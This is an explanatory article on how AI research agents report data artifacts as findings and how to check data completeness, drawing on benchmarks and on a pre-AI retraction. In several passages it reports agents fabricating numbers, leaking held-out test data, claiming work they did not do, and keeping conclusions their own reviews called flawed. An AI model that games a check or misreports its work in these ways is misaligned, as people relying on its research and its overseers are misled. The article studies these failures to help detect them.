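# Catching data-artifact findings in empirical research produced by AI agents

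## What a data-artifact finding is

A data artifact is a pattern in data that comes from how a source serves, stores or samples them, or from how code processes them, rather than from the world the data describe. A data-artifact finding is a data artifact that a study reports as a fact about the world. The problem is old, but it has become more pressing because AI systems now gather data, analyse them and write complete papers, and their readers have to decide whether the results are real.

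In a hypothetical case, an AI agent studying a discussion site requests posts from the site's data service, receives 100, counts them by month and finds none earlier than October. It writes, "Activity on the site began in October," and adds the plausible explanation that a popular newsletter linked to the site that month. The site is six years old, but its data service returns only the newest 100 posts by default, and the oldest of those dates from October.

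Programs request data from one another through an application programming interface, or API. An API default is what the service does when a request leaves a setting out. Many services split long results into pages, and a program must request each page to get all the data. GitHub's *About pagination*, a help page of the code-hosting site, gives an example in which a request with default settings for one project's open issues (bug reports and suggestions) returns 30 of more than 1,600. The response includes the next page's address in its header, a block of technical information separate from the data, so code that reads only the data gets 30 issues and no error message.

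### From an event to a sentence

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a study itself, by fetching data, running code and writing up the result. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, to include any system driven by a language model that executes at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. Some agents now cover every stage. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed large literatures, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and compiled finished papers. People supplied credentials, fixed problems in the surrounding software and, late in the work, extended a deadline and asked for a more accessible rewrite.

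An artifact can enter at any of the steps that produce a number in such a paper. A source records something that happens in the world, and an API returns some of the records to the agent, which saves them in a table. Code computes an estimate from the table, and the agent reports the estimate in a sentence.

An artifact can enter before the agent does anything, because the source may record something other than the event. In May 2014 the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight published charts and a map of kidnappings in Nigeria, using data from GDELT, an automated catalogue of events in the news. The site counted 151 kidnappings for 14 April, the day of the mass abduction of schoolgirls in Chibok. These were 151 reports of one event, as OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data* explains. The number of news stories in the catalogue had also grown steeply over the years, which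 would make the charted counts rise even if kidnappings had stayed level.

The map also overrepresented the centre of Nigeria, because GDELT entered that location when a news report gave none. FiveThirtyEight acknowledged this in its correction, which Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) reprinted. Such an entry is a placeholder value, which fills a field when there is no real observation. Another example would be a price of 0.50 for a market that nobody trades.

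The API through which an agent gets its data may return only part of the record. GitHub's feed of recent activity on a project holds at most 300 events, none older than 30 days, however old the project is, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*. GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) announced that this window would shrink from 90 days to 30 on 30 January 2025. If an agent took the earliest event in the feed as the start of a project with steady but light activity, the same request would have put that start about two months later after the change than before it.

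The agent's own requests can shape the data just as much. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs by eight combinations of model and agent software. One agent, assembling a literature review, sent 15 broad queries to a catalogue of publications, took roughly the top 1,000 hits from each and collected 8,729 works. It reported that 4% met its inclusion criteria. That percentage depends mostly on how many irrelevant works the queries returned. Narrower queries would have produced a higher percentage from the same literature.

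Next the agent has to turn the response into a table, and it can misread the format. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) describes a synthetic biobank in which agents can buy experiments. Agents misread the format in 16 (11%) of the 143 episodes in which they received results. Most of these episodes involved weaker models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misread results in 9 of 18 episodes, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 39. A correctly parsed table can still mislead if it is a snapshot, a copy of the source at one moment. It omits posts that users deleted before that moment, and a field such as "last login" keeps only its latest value.

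Artifacts can also come from the analysis code, often from how it handles missing values. In 2019 a team reported in *Nature*, from historical records on 414 societies, that belief in moralising gods coincided with the growth of societies of over a million people. According to LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions*, 61% of the observations on such gods were labelled "unknown", and the analysis treated them as absence of belief. The team retracted the paper after a critique. The corrected version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, reports that correcting the treatment of missing data does not significantly change the main findings. An artifact in the analysis is therefore a reason to redo the work, but it does not prove the conclusion false.

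An estimate can also be wrong because it relies on a bad reference value. One agent in the collection of Fei and colleagues simulated zinc in cancer cells and reported rises of 640-fold and 1,300-fold. It had set the zinc level in the healthy cell at 0.46 picomolar, although its own report gave the normal range as roughly 10 to 100 picomolar.

The last step is to word the finding accurately. In the constructed case, it is true that "the oldest post in the table dates from October" but false that "activity began in October". FiveThirtyEight's correction depended on a similarly small change, from "kidnappings" to "media reports of kidnappings".

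### Fabrication, leakage, selective reporting and noise

Several other errors also produce false numerical claims. Most of the differences between them are visible in the run records, meaning the code, data files, logs and transcripts that an agent leaves behind.

A fabricated number does not come from any run. Fei and colleagues describe a report that listed the energy use of a neural network with half its connections removed as about 596 picojoules. The agent's results file held 1,191.4 for that network, the same as for the intact one, and no code had computed the lower figure. In the October case, by contrast, the run records would contain the request, the response, the table and the line of code that finds the earliest date.

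Leakage means that the answers to a test reach the analysis being tested. Another agent in the same collection, which had to set cut-offs for a classifier, called the scoring service 128 times to try different cut-offs and kept those that did best on the hidden test data. The resulting accuracy was correctly measured on that data, but it no longer showed how the classifier handles unseen cases.

Selective reporting can happen even with sound data, whenever someone runs many analyses and chooses which to show. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents the same US health survey from 2017–2018. They told one to find that higher vitamin D goes with less depression and the other to find no link, both by defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first agent reported a drop of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire for every 10 nmol/L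 of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported a change of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060. Per 10 nmol/L, the second interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06 and contains the first estimate, so the estimates conflict less than the conclusions do. Still, a reader who saw only one of the analyses would see a conclusion that the instructions had set in advance.

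Noise is chance variation. In simulated patient data, an agent named one metabolic index the best predictor of coronary disease because it led by 0.004 in AUC, a measure of how well a score separates the sick from the healthy. That lead was within the variation between repeated splits of the data, and a fresh sample might well have put another index on top. A data artifact is more likely to recur when the data are collected again in the same way. Anyone who asks the discussion site for its newest 100 posts ten times in an afternoon will get much the same October start each time. Fei and colleagues put bugs, code anomalies and noise into a single category, "Artifacts as Insights", which they found in 52.4% of runs, so that figure covers more than data-artifact findings.

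The error is hard to see because the result holds up under ordinary checks. Suppose a careful reader tests the October paper. The code runs without a warning, the monthly counts add up to 100, and the earliest date in the table is in October. Rerunning the same code on the same data gives October again. These checks would help catch a fabricated number or an arithmetic mistake, but none of them examines the posts that were never included in the table.

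Readers often cannot reproduce a run. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values that make a random process repeatable) needed to do so.

### A precedent from before AI agents

In March 2015 the sociologists Amelia Karraker and Kenzie Latham published a study of 2,701 marriages in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50. They reported that marriages were 6% more likely to end if the wife fell seriously ill, and found no such effect when the husband did. Newspapers covered the study widely. A few months later they retracted the paper because of an error in one line of code. Retraction Watch's *To our horror* (2015) prints the line beside its correction.

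The line of code marked a marriage as ended by divorce whenever a recorded change for either spouse was not zero. Stata, the statistics program the authors used, stores a missing value as a special symbol, which is also not equal to zero, so the code counted couples who had left the survey as divorced. The program ran normally. Senior colleagues read drafts, the authors presented the work at conferences, and the paper went through several rounds of peer review.

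I-Fen Lin and Susan Brown were studying late divorce in the same survey and found the error because their own estimate was 5%, while the paper's was 32%. When they asked about the gap, Karraker sent them the code the same day, and they spotted the faulty line. Retraction Watch's *Divorce study felled by a coding error gets a second chance* (2015) gives the corrected figures: 6% of the marriages ended in divorce, and 35% dropped out of the survey, where the original paper had put dropouts below 1%. Roughly four in five of the supposed divorces were not divorces, so the original comparison probably reflected who stopped answering more than who divorced. After the correction, the difference between husbands and wives disappeared for illness in general and remained only for heart problems. The journal's editor, Gilbert Gee, wrote that he would not be surprised if such errors were fairly common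 and the known ones only the "tip of the iceberg".

An agent can make the same mistake, but one difference is the volume of analyses it can produce. Fa and Culjak point out that human time and expertise used to limit how many plausible analyses anyone could produce, which kept the total at least partly manageable for peer review. Agents remove that limit. They could also help, because an agent can try to refute an analysis as easily as it produced it, but someone has to ask it to.

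Agents also explain whatever results they get. In one run from Fei and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a method that infers the time of day from gene activity and tested it on artificial data. The program predicted about 11.5 hours for every input, and its 16.7% accuracy was no better than guessing. This behavior indicates a broken program, but the agent concluded that the method "exploits non-linear and non-sinusoidal features in biological expression data". A fluent explanation makes a result feel understood, and this one obscured a fault that a glance at the predictions would have exposed.

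Often nobody looks at the raw rows. In each of the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft, and the human only set the API key and opened the terminal. In that setup, no person sees the raw rows unless someone opens the files afterwards. Looking does help. A reader commenting on the divorce retraction said they had made the same mistake with missing values and noticed it while browsing the data.

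### The order of the checks

The first check is whether the data are complete, because a missing record leaves no odd value to notice. The second is what the values mean, since a complete table may still be full of placeholders, or a column headed "kidnappings" may contain news reports. Sanity checks then test whether the result behaves as a real effect would. One of these is the negative control, a test on a case where the true effect is absent, so any effect that appears must be false.

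An independent rebuild takes more work, because someone has to reproduce the result from the original source with new code and without the first agent's files. Lin and Brown came close to this when they made their own estimate from the same survey.

Review comes last, and its value depends on what the reviewer can see. In a paper-only review, the reviewer sees only the manuscript. In a review with run records, the reviewer can also read the code and data, and preferably run the code. Both kinds are measured by the detection rate, which is the share of real errors the reviewer finds, and the number of false alarms, which are reported errors that don't exist.

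## How often research agents report artifacts as findings, and why

Fei and colleagues report the closest figure to a measured rate, 52.4% for their broad category "Artifacts as Insights". The figure comes from AutoResearchEval, a collection of runs on 100 tasks that they built from published science. In 70 of the tasks, the agent read a summary of what a field believed and what remained unexplained. A later paper had answered the open question. The task description left out that paper's method and result, but agents could search the web, and some found the paper. The other 30 tasks set a numerical target, such as the best published score. Eight agents each attempted every task once, with up to four hours per attempt to plan, search the literature, experiment, analyse, write a paper and review it.

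Experts read complete runs, including the code and logs, and sorted the faults they saw into 45 patterns. An AI judge then looked for those patterns in all 800 runs.

### What the 52.4% includes

"Artifacts as Insights" means "misinterpreting system bugs, code anomalies, or statistical noise as major scientific breakthroughs." The judge considered the pattern established in 419 runs and raised it with reservations in 62 more.

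The definition does not mention data sources, and the one worked example does not involve one. In that example, a broken program predicted about 11.5 hours for every input, whether the test data contained much noise or little. The word "collapse" appears 53 times in the agent's log. The agent had generated the test data itself, so the fault lay in its own pipeline and not in how an outside source served or stored data.

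Errors that start in the data can also be classified under other headings. The literature review with the 4% inclusion rate illustrates "Low Signal-to-Noise Prioritization", which the judge found in only 9 runs. The zinc simulation illustrates "Unvetted Data Quality & Units", which was found in 179. In another case, an agent counted the documents that mentioned all three of its chosen narrow technical topics. It found 29, where chance alone would predict about 51, and concluded that researchers had been studying the topics in isolation. But documents cluster by subject, so almost any three narrow terms will appear together less often than chance predicts. Fei and colleagues use this case to illustrate a gap between method and conclusion. The run received an automated score of 0.82 out of 1 because its conclusion resembled the original paper's.

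A run can show several patterns, so some of these cases may also be among the 419. But the published counts do not show how many of the 419 began with a data source, or how many data-artifact findings are not among the 419. The rate for data-artifact findings alone is probably lower than 52.4%, because many agents worked on data they had simulated.

### How reliable the judge is

The judge was Claude Opus 5, running as an agent that could open the run records and execute code. To validate it, three experts labelled 50 runs. After five rounds of refining the definitions, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts confirmed 85.4% of the judge's hits (its precision), and its detection rate was 80.7%.

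If those averages held for "Artifacts as Insights", about 358 of the 419 hits would be correct, and the judge would have missed about 85 others. The two kinds of error would almost cancel out, leaving a true rate near 55%.

But the averages cover all 45 patterns, and Fei and colleagues publish no separate figures for this one. If precision on this pattern were 60%, with the average detection rate, the true rate would fall to 39%. If the detection rate were 60%, with average precision, the true rate would rise to about 75%. Even separate figures would have left considerable uncertainty. At the overall rate, 50 runs contain about 26 hits, and if 22 of those were correct, the 95% confidence interval for precision would run from roughly 66% to 94%.

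The judge also had to meet a quota. An automated checker normally rejected an analysis that listed fewer than 28 issues, and after a rejection the judge had to list at least five more than before. The instructions asked for real problems and for credit where an agent had done well, and a later step could leave an issue without a label. But a judge that must find 28 faults in a study will probably still include some weak ones.

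One concern is that the judge may have marked faults much more often in the full collection than in the validation sample. It recorded 12,712 hits in the full collection, or almost 16 per run. On the 50 validation runs, its accuracy of 92.1%, together with its precision and detection rate, implies only about 10 hits per run if all three figures pool every run and pattern. A different method of averaging might explain the gap.

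*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gives another reason for caution about AI judges. Three AI readers agreed only moderately with human experts about the agents' reports. They also disagreed with one another about how often agents drew conclusions from invalid evidence, so the study relies on the experts' figures.

The 52.4% figure therefore supports no claim more precise than "about half of runs, under a broad definition." The collection contains no papers by human researchers, so it cannot show whether people would do better on the same tasks.

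### Integrity failures that are not artifacts

A second large test had an even higher failure rate, but mostly because of different faults. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, one for each follow-up. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check.

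A paper failed if it missed any item on the integrity list. This strict rule explains little of the result, since 104 papers would still fail if the pass mark were 90% of the items. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times, and an item counted as passed only if at least three gradings agreed.

The most common fault, found in 90 papers, was a mismatch between the paper and its code. In 85 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. These are reporting failures, and some are fabrication. There was also leakage in 23 papers, which used held-out test data during development. Only one category, misleading comparisons or conclusions (21 papers), could plausibly include data-artifact findings, and it does not count them separately. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which re-examines the same 135 papers, notes that an integrity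 verdict records that a paper failed but not how.

A data-artifact finding like the one in the hypothetical October paper could pass this check, because its numbers match the run records. Lee and colleagues also removed one common source of trouble by downloading the necessary data in advance and placing them in each agent's workspace. The 114 failures therefore don't show how often agents report data artifacts, and the 21 papers that passed may still contain some.

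Tests of agents that answer questions from data are more relevant to this problem. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) traces the causes of 790 wrong values. Using the wrong slice of data caused 40.5% of them, and computation errors caused 9.1%. Another 26.4% came from outside evidence, such as documents and web pages.

A table can also look correct while its contents are wrong. On the dashboard tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, 66.9% of the data sources that had the required structure scored zero on their values. Both studies compared the agents' output with known answers, which the reader of a new finding doesn't have.

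### Whether stronger models do better

The models that Fei and colleagues tested differ greatly in how often they fabricate, but hardly at all in how often they report artifacts. The table covers three of the patterns and shows the number of runs, out of 100 per model, in which the judge found each one.

| Model | Artifacts as Insights | Fabricated results | Flaw noted, conclusion unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
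| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50 | 3 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 3 | 82 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46 | 6 | 84 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45 | 6 | 87 |
| MiniMax M3 | 64 | 19 | 84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60 | 23 | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54 | 29 | 87 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 50 | 36 | 92 |

Fabrication varies twelvefold across models, while artifact counts range only from 45 to 64. A chi-square test on the artifact counts gives p ≈ 0.09, so chance could account for much of their spread. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 almost never invented results, yet each reported an artifact as a finding in half its runs.

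GPT-5 mini has the lowest artifact count, but this is weak evidence of caution because it stopped prematurely in 44 of its runs, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8 and 6 for Sonnet 5. An agent that stops early may not report any finding.

Fei and colleagues expect stronger models to keep making unsupported claims, because agents can already catch these claims by comparing their reports with their own files, but nothing requires them to. Lee and colleagues did impose such a requirement, telling every agent in advance that the numbers in its paper must trace to a log entry, yet six of the nine agents failed the integrity check on every paper. Newer models did better, which counts partly against Fei and colleagues' prediction. All 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 had mismatches with their code, but only 5 by Claude Opus 5.5 did, and none by GPT-6 Astra.

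The result for GPT-6 Astra has two weaknesses. The model ran in different agent software from the two Claude models, which may explain part of its lead, and it graded its own papers along with the others.

There is also a hint of progress on errors that start in the data. One task in *Argo-Bench* is to determine whether discount offers paid off, separately for members and non-members of a scheme. Only Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced the right table, and they differed from the other models in how they determined who had been a member when the offer went out. An agent that used current membership instead would put anyone who had since joined or left in the wrong group. This is only one task, though, and AutoResearchEval has no results for these newer models.

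### Why agents do not stop at an implausible result

In one AutoResearchEval run, MiniMax M3 simulated how damage to the negative electrode would show up in a battery's voltage. In the simulation, the damage became detectable only once the electrode had lost 122% of its active material, which is impossible. The study that inspired the task had detected such damage. A tenfold error in units caused the result, but the agent explained it through the physics of graphite and called it "a critical finding that contradicts the paper's optimistic claim".

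Fei and colleagues attribute such cases to a missing "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking a result against the evidence, revising it when the two disagree, and asking whether the method was sound. They place "Artifacts as Insights" among the failures at the checking step, where the agent often has both the claim and a file that contradicts it but never compares them.

Studies of other agents describe similar behavior. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. In most of those runs, the agent's report claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 44 runs in which a verification step approved an error. Sixteen of the errors began as wrong decisions, another 16 as fabrications and 4 as misread observations, so no single check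 would have caught them all. The paper also cites earlier research finding that a checker adds little if it has only the first agent's information.

That earlier finding matters especially for data artifacts, because the run records may not contain the contradicting evidence. The October agent's files might contain a clue, such as a count of exactly 100 or the address of a next page, but not the older posts. A check that the agent builds from its own files can then repeat the omission. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then based a completeness check on that program's list, and the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

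Agents also fail to act on problems they have noticed. In 82.5% of the AutoResearchEval runs, the agent wrote down a serious flaw during its review and left the conclusion unchanged. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 reported that a catalyst model favoured one mirror-image form of a molecule by about 2.0 kcal/mol, while a control model gave exactly zero. It still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, even though it had noted in its review that the control used identical sets of positions for both forms, which guaranteed the zero, and that one repeat of the main calculation gave the opposite sign.

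Another agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. Its review called the headline result "uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken one line of code.

Fei and colleagues' explanation is that a self-review is only more text, and nothing in the system forces the report to change in response. Their own instructions probably contributed, because they told the agent to append a review naming the weakest point in its argument, and to hedge if the evidence was weak, but included no step for redoing the analysis. The results form also asked for a "one-sentence finding that resolves the open question", which left little room for the agent to report that its program was broken.

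The shared instructions make it harder to blame the models alone. Fei and colleagues do so because the same patterns recur across all eight agents, but six of the models ran in the same agent software, and no model ran in more than one. The 82.5% is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers warn that their judge is less reliable on patterns of this kind, which can't be identified without seeing the agent's reasoning.

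Time pressure may be another cause, but it cannot be the only one. Lee and colleagues set no time limit and restarted agents for up to five rounds of improvement. In 58 of the 64 runs they inspected by hand, agents accepted weak checks or ignored contrary evidence. In 34, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a poorer solution instead of fixing it. Across the benchmark, an agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones.

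Repairing errors seems to be a separate difficulty from detecting them. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases, but many errors escaped the checks. When a check did correctly expose an error, the agents repaired it only 49% of the time on average, ranging from 24% to 76% across models. In some of the other cases, the agent may have tried to repair the error and failed, which is a lesser fault than publishing a result it has called uninterpretable.

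An agent that continues when it should stop sometimes still avoids reporting a false conclusion. For *DMAIC-Bench*, experts read the final reports from 32 cases in which an agent had continued past a point where the evidence was invalid. Seventeen reports stated a conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence ruled out. The other 15 withheld the invalid number or used an acceptable substitute.

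Fei and colleagues suggest that software could refuse a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. This would help only with flaws that the agent has written down. In one run, MiniMax M3 counted a factor twice in a power analysis, a calculation of how likely a study is to detect a real effect. It got 23%, where the standard method gives 8–14%, and in its self-review it called the calculation "the most publishable insight in the paper". In 62.8% of runs, the judge found a critical flaw that the agent had missed in its final review.

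Agents very rarely invented faults when reviewing their own work. The judge found only three runs in which this happened, and all three were borderline. Someone deciding whether to believe an agent's paper should therefore read its self-review before its abstract, because any serious flaw listed there is probably real. A self-review that lists no serious flaws is much weaker evidence that the paper is sound.

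## Checking that the data are complete

A request can finish without an error and still return only part of the data. An agent's review of its own work cannot cover records it never received, so a completeness check has to establish from the source how much data exists.

### How a successful request returns part of the data

The simplest cause is a default row limit. *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010) describes the search service of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs many of the main databases in biology. By default, a search returns at most 20 record identifiers, and users can raise that limit to 10,000. In one of NCBI's sample responses, 255,147 records match the query, but the response lists only 20 identifiers. The response also includes the total, but code that reads only the list of identifiers misses it.

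Paging through the results does not always recover the rest. PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, has a search service that cannot go past the first 10,000 matches, so a program has to split a larger query, for instance by date. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search* gives a limit of 1,000 results per search. Records can also move between pages while a program is fetching them. In a newest-first list, a new record pushes an older one onto the next page, and the program receives the older one twice. If a record is deleted from a page the program has already fetched, a later record moves up onto that page and the program misses it.

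When a download stops early, the sort order determines which records it includes. A newest-first list makes activity seem to start later than it did, while a list sorted by relevance over-represents close matches. The default order differs between NCBI's databases, and NCBI warns that it may also differ from the order on its web pages. Someone who checks an agent's first 20 records against the website may therefore see different records.

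Some services return only recent data by default. A request to the US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake catalogue covers the last 30 days if it gives no start date. The standard search on X, the social network, covers only the last seven days.

A default filter can distort a trend even when the program fetches every page. GitHub lists only open issues unless the request specifies that closed ones be included. Older issues have had more time to be closed, so an agent that counts open issues by the month they were filed may find a rise in bug reports even if the number filed each month stayed the same.

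Rate limits, timeouts and missing permissions can also remove records. NCBI allows three requests per second without an access key and ten with one. Above that limit, it returns an error message instead of data. NCBI's sample error message includes a field called "count" with the value 11, which presumably refers to requests, but a poorly written program could save it as the number of matching records. A program that extracts a list of records from the message will find none and may save an empty list. When a GitHub search times out, GitHub returns the matches found so far, with a field marking the results as possibly incomplete. If a search covers several projects and the user lacks access to one, GitHub omits that project without any message.

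An agent's own code can discard the warning that data are incomplete. A sample script from GitHub for collecting every page of results deletes the total and the marker for incomplete results from each response, and turns a response with no data into an empty list. This is reasonable in a short demonstration, but an agent that copies the script loses the two fields that would reveal missing data.

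Returning an error when a request exceeds a limit is safer for research than silently truncating the results. USGS rejects any request that would return more than 20,000 earthquakes, so an agent cannot mistake a truncated list for the whole catalogue. Limits also change over time. In January 2019, NCBI allowed up to 100,000 identifiers per search, but it now allows only 10,000. An agent that relies on older documentation from its training data may assume the wrong limit.

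### A surge created by a row limit

Suppose a source holds 100 records for each month of a year, and its data service returns only the newest 250 by default. An agent requests the year's records and counts them by month. The last column of the table shows what the agent would have received if the service had returned the oldest 250 instead.

| Month | In the source | Newest 250 | Oldest 250 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
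| January | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| February | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| March | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| April to September | 100 each | 0 | 0 |
| October | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| November | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| December | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole year | 1,200 | 250 | 250 |

The agent reports that nothing happened for nine months and that activity then surged. In fact activity was flat all year.

The most direct check is to compare the number of rows with the source's own total, which is 1,200 in this case. Both NCBI and USGS accept requests that return only a count. If a service gives no total, one can be worked out, to within a page, from the page size and the number of the last page. In an example on a GitHub help page, a list of issues shown two at a time ends on page 7,715, so it has 15,429 or 15,430 entries. The same help page mentions only "over 1600 open issues", perhaps because GitHub's issue lists include proposed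 code changes. The check therefore depends on knowing what the total counts.

A count request can also have the same defaults as the data request. At USGS the two take the same parameters, so a count with no start date presumably covers the same 30 days as the data, and the numbers will agree. The count request should therefore state its dates and filters. Even then, the count includes only records the service can search. NCBI notes that a growing number of new sequence records are missing from its search index, so search totals leave them out.

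A round number of rows is another clue, and the only one available to a reader who has just the paper. The agent in the example received exactly 250 records. Counts of 20, 30, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are also suspicious, because they are common limits. fulll, which publishes a tool for searching code on GitHub, tells users that 1,000 results with a full last page may mean that others are missing. The count before any cleaning is the one to check. If the agent had removed 13 duplicates, the paper would report 237 records, which would not stand out. A round number can also occur by chance, as the true total in this example does.

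Reversing the sort order gives a more decisive answer. The oldest 250 records show 100 in January, 100 in February, 50 in March and none afterwards, so the data now appear to show a collapse instead of a surge. The two results cannot both describe the whole year, and the half-filled month in each is where the service stopped returning records. This test detects row limits but not default date ranges. If the service returned only the last 30 days, reversing the order would return the same records in reverse. An oldest record dated almost exactly 30 days before the request would then suggest a default date range.

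In both situations, the agent can check for missing data by requesting a period known to have some. If someone remembers a discussion from May, the agent can ask for May alone, and the service returns 100 records for a month that was empty in the first table. To test for a default filter, the agent has to request a record that the filter would exclude, such as a bug report the project closed last year.

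These checks show only that the rows arrived. They do not detect rows that contain no real observation, such as those filled with placeholder prices, and they are less thorough than fetching the data again by another route. But most take a single request, so there is little reason to skip them.

### Missing Ebola sequences

Missing records can change a scientific conclusion slightly or shift it by decades. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), which Anthropic published, describes a query for Ebola genomes from the 2014 epidemic in West Africa. The query covered Zaire ebolavirus sequences at least 15,200 bases long, collected from human patients in Africa between 1 January and 20 June 2014. It also limited ambiguous bases and excluded samples grown in the laboratory. People using the NCBI Virus database's website established that the correct number was 266. Claude Sonnet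 4, with web search and code execution, received the same prompt three times and returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences.

To estimate when the outbreak began, the researchers used each set to build a family tree of the virus and date its most recent common ancestor. The manually collected set gave January 2014, in line with earlier studies. One of the two smallest sets gave 1922. The set of 106 gave April 2014; it lacked the sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic began.

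The three-month error is more dangerous. Any virologist would question an origin in 1922, but Luebbert describes the set of 106 as superficially plausible. That set was also the largest of the three results, so an agent that ran the query three times and kept the largest would have reported the April date.

The same kind of variation appeared when the team looked for existing mutations in the parts of the virus that two antibody drugs bind to. Sonnet 4's first set came close to the manual result, the second missed most of the mutated positions, and the third highlighted different positions.

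The Ebola query comes from a larger test in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 120 queries about 40 pathogens and found the correct count for each by hand. Six agents then attempted every query three times, first on their own and then with gget virus, a program the researchers built to run such queries the same way each time. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent's count was exactly right.

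| Agent | On its own | With gget virus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 92.8 |
| Biomni | 22.5 | 90.0 |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3 | 99.7 |

Part of the difficulty is that one of NCBI's interfaces delivers at most 1,000 records per batch, and long downloads often stop partway and are hard to resume. The program detects such failures and retries with a different batch size. It also applies filters otherwise available only on the website.

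Filters caused many of the other errors. One query asked for influenza A sequences from Korea. Three records qualified, but their location field was empty and their region was "Asia". Only the virus name, such as "A/Korea/426/1968(H2N2)", showed that they came from Korea, so an agent that filtered on location would find nothing. The program searches all three fields. Some agents returned too many sequences more often than too few, which also suggests misapplied filters. The scores therefore measure the whole retrieval task, not just truncation. Luebbert does not trace the missing Ebola sequences to a particular step, so Sonnet 4 may have lost them in filtering rather than paging.

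The test could also overstate how well the agents did. It compares only counts, so an agent that returned 266 wrong sequences would pass. The researchers repeated or excluded runs that failed with a visible error, so the scores mostly reflect mistakes that nobody would notice. The test's designers also built the program that did so well on it.

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. Sonnet 4 was already old at the time of the study, and the researchers say biosafety restrictions kept them from using some newer models. Luebbert thinks agents may soon navigate such databases well enough to be accurate without special tools, although a fixed program would still be cheaper and easier to audit.

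Repeating the same query can miss errors. On its own, GPT-5.5 gave almost perfectly consistent counts across the three runs of each query, yet about 9% of those counts were wrong. Varying the request is more informative. Nasri and colleagues call a retrieval deterministic if its result is complete, the same on every repeat, and independent of details such as paging, batching and response order. A reader can test for that independence by fetching the data with a different page size and comparing the identifiers.

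### What agents do with truncated data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced faults themselves, whereas the virus study counted wrong retrievals without controlling what went wrong. They gave four agents 30 tasks that involved files, databases and a small web server. In each run, the agent's first call to a chosen tool triggered one of nine faults, such as a timeout, a refused permission, a locked database or a truncated result. Every task had another route to the answer. The researchers collected 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and an AI judge compared each final answer with the correct one.

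In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a revenue table. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call every confident wrong answer a fabrication, but this one is a data-artifact finding rather than an invented number, because the agent correctly added the rows it had and wrongly described them as all the rows.

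Across all nine faults, 17.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. When the data were truncated, the rate was 38.3%, the highest for any fault. When the system denied permission to read a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, and in 78.1% the agent reported the failure or gave no result.

The 38.3% probably understates how often truncated data lead to a wrong answer. It covers all 324 runs in which the researchers planned to truncate data, but in 17 of them the agent never made the call that would trigger the fault, and in another 84 the response contained nothing to truncate. Only the other 223 runs had damaged data. If all of the roughly 124 wrong answers came from those runs, the rate would be about 56%. Some of the wrong answers may have had other causes, so the true rate may be lower.

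In a more controlled comparison, the fault occurred in the same tool at the same point, and only the tool's response varied. The agents gave wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it explicitly refused. The contrast was sharpest for DeepSeek-V4, the most accurate of the four agents, which gave wrong answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. For the weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 37% and 33%.

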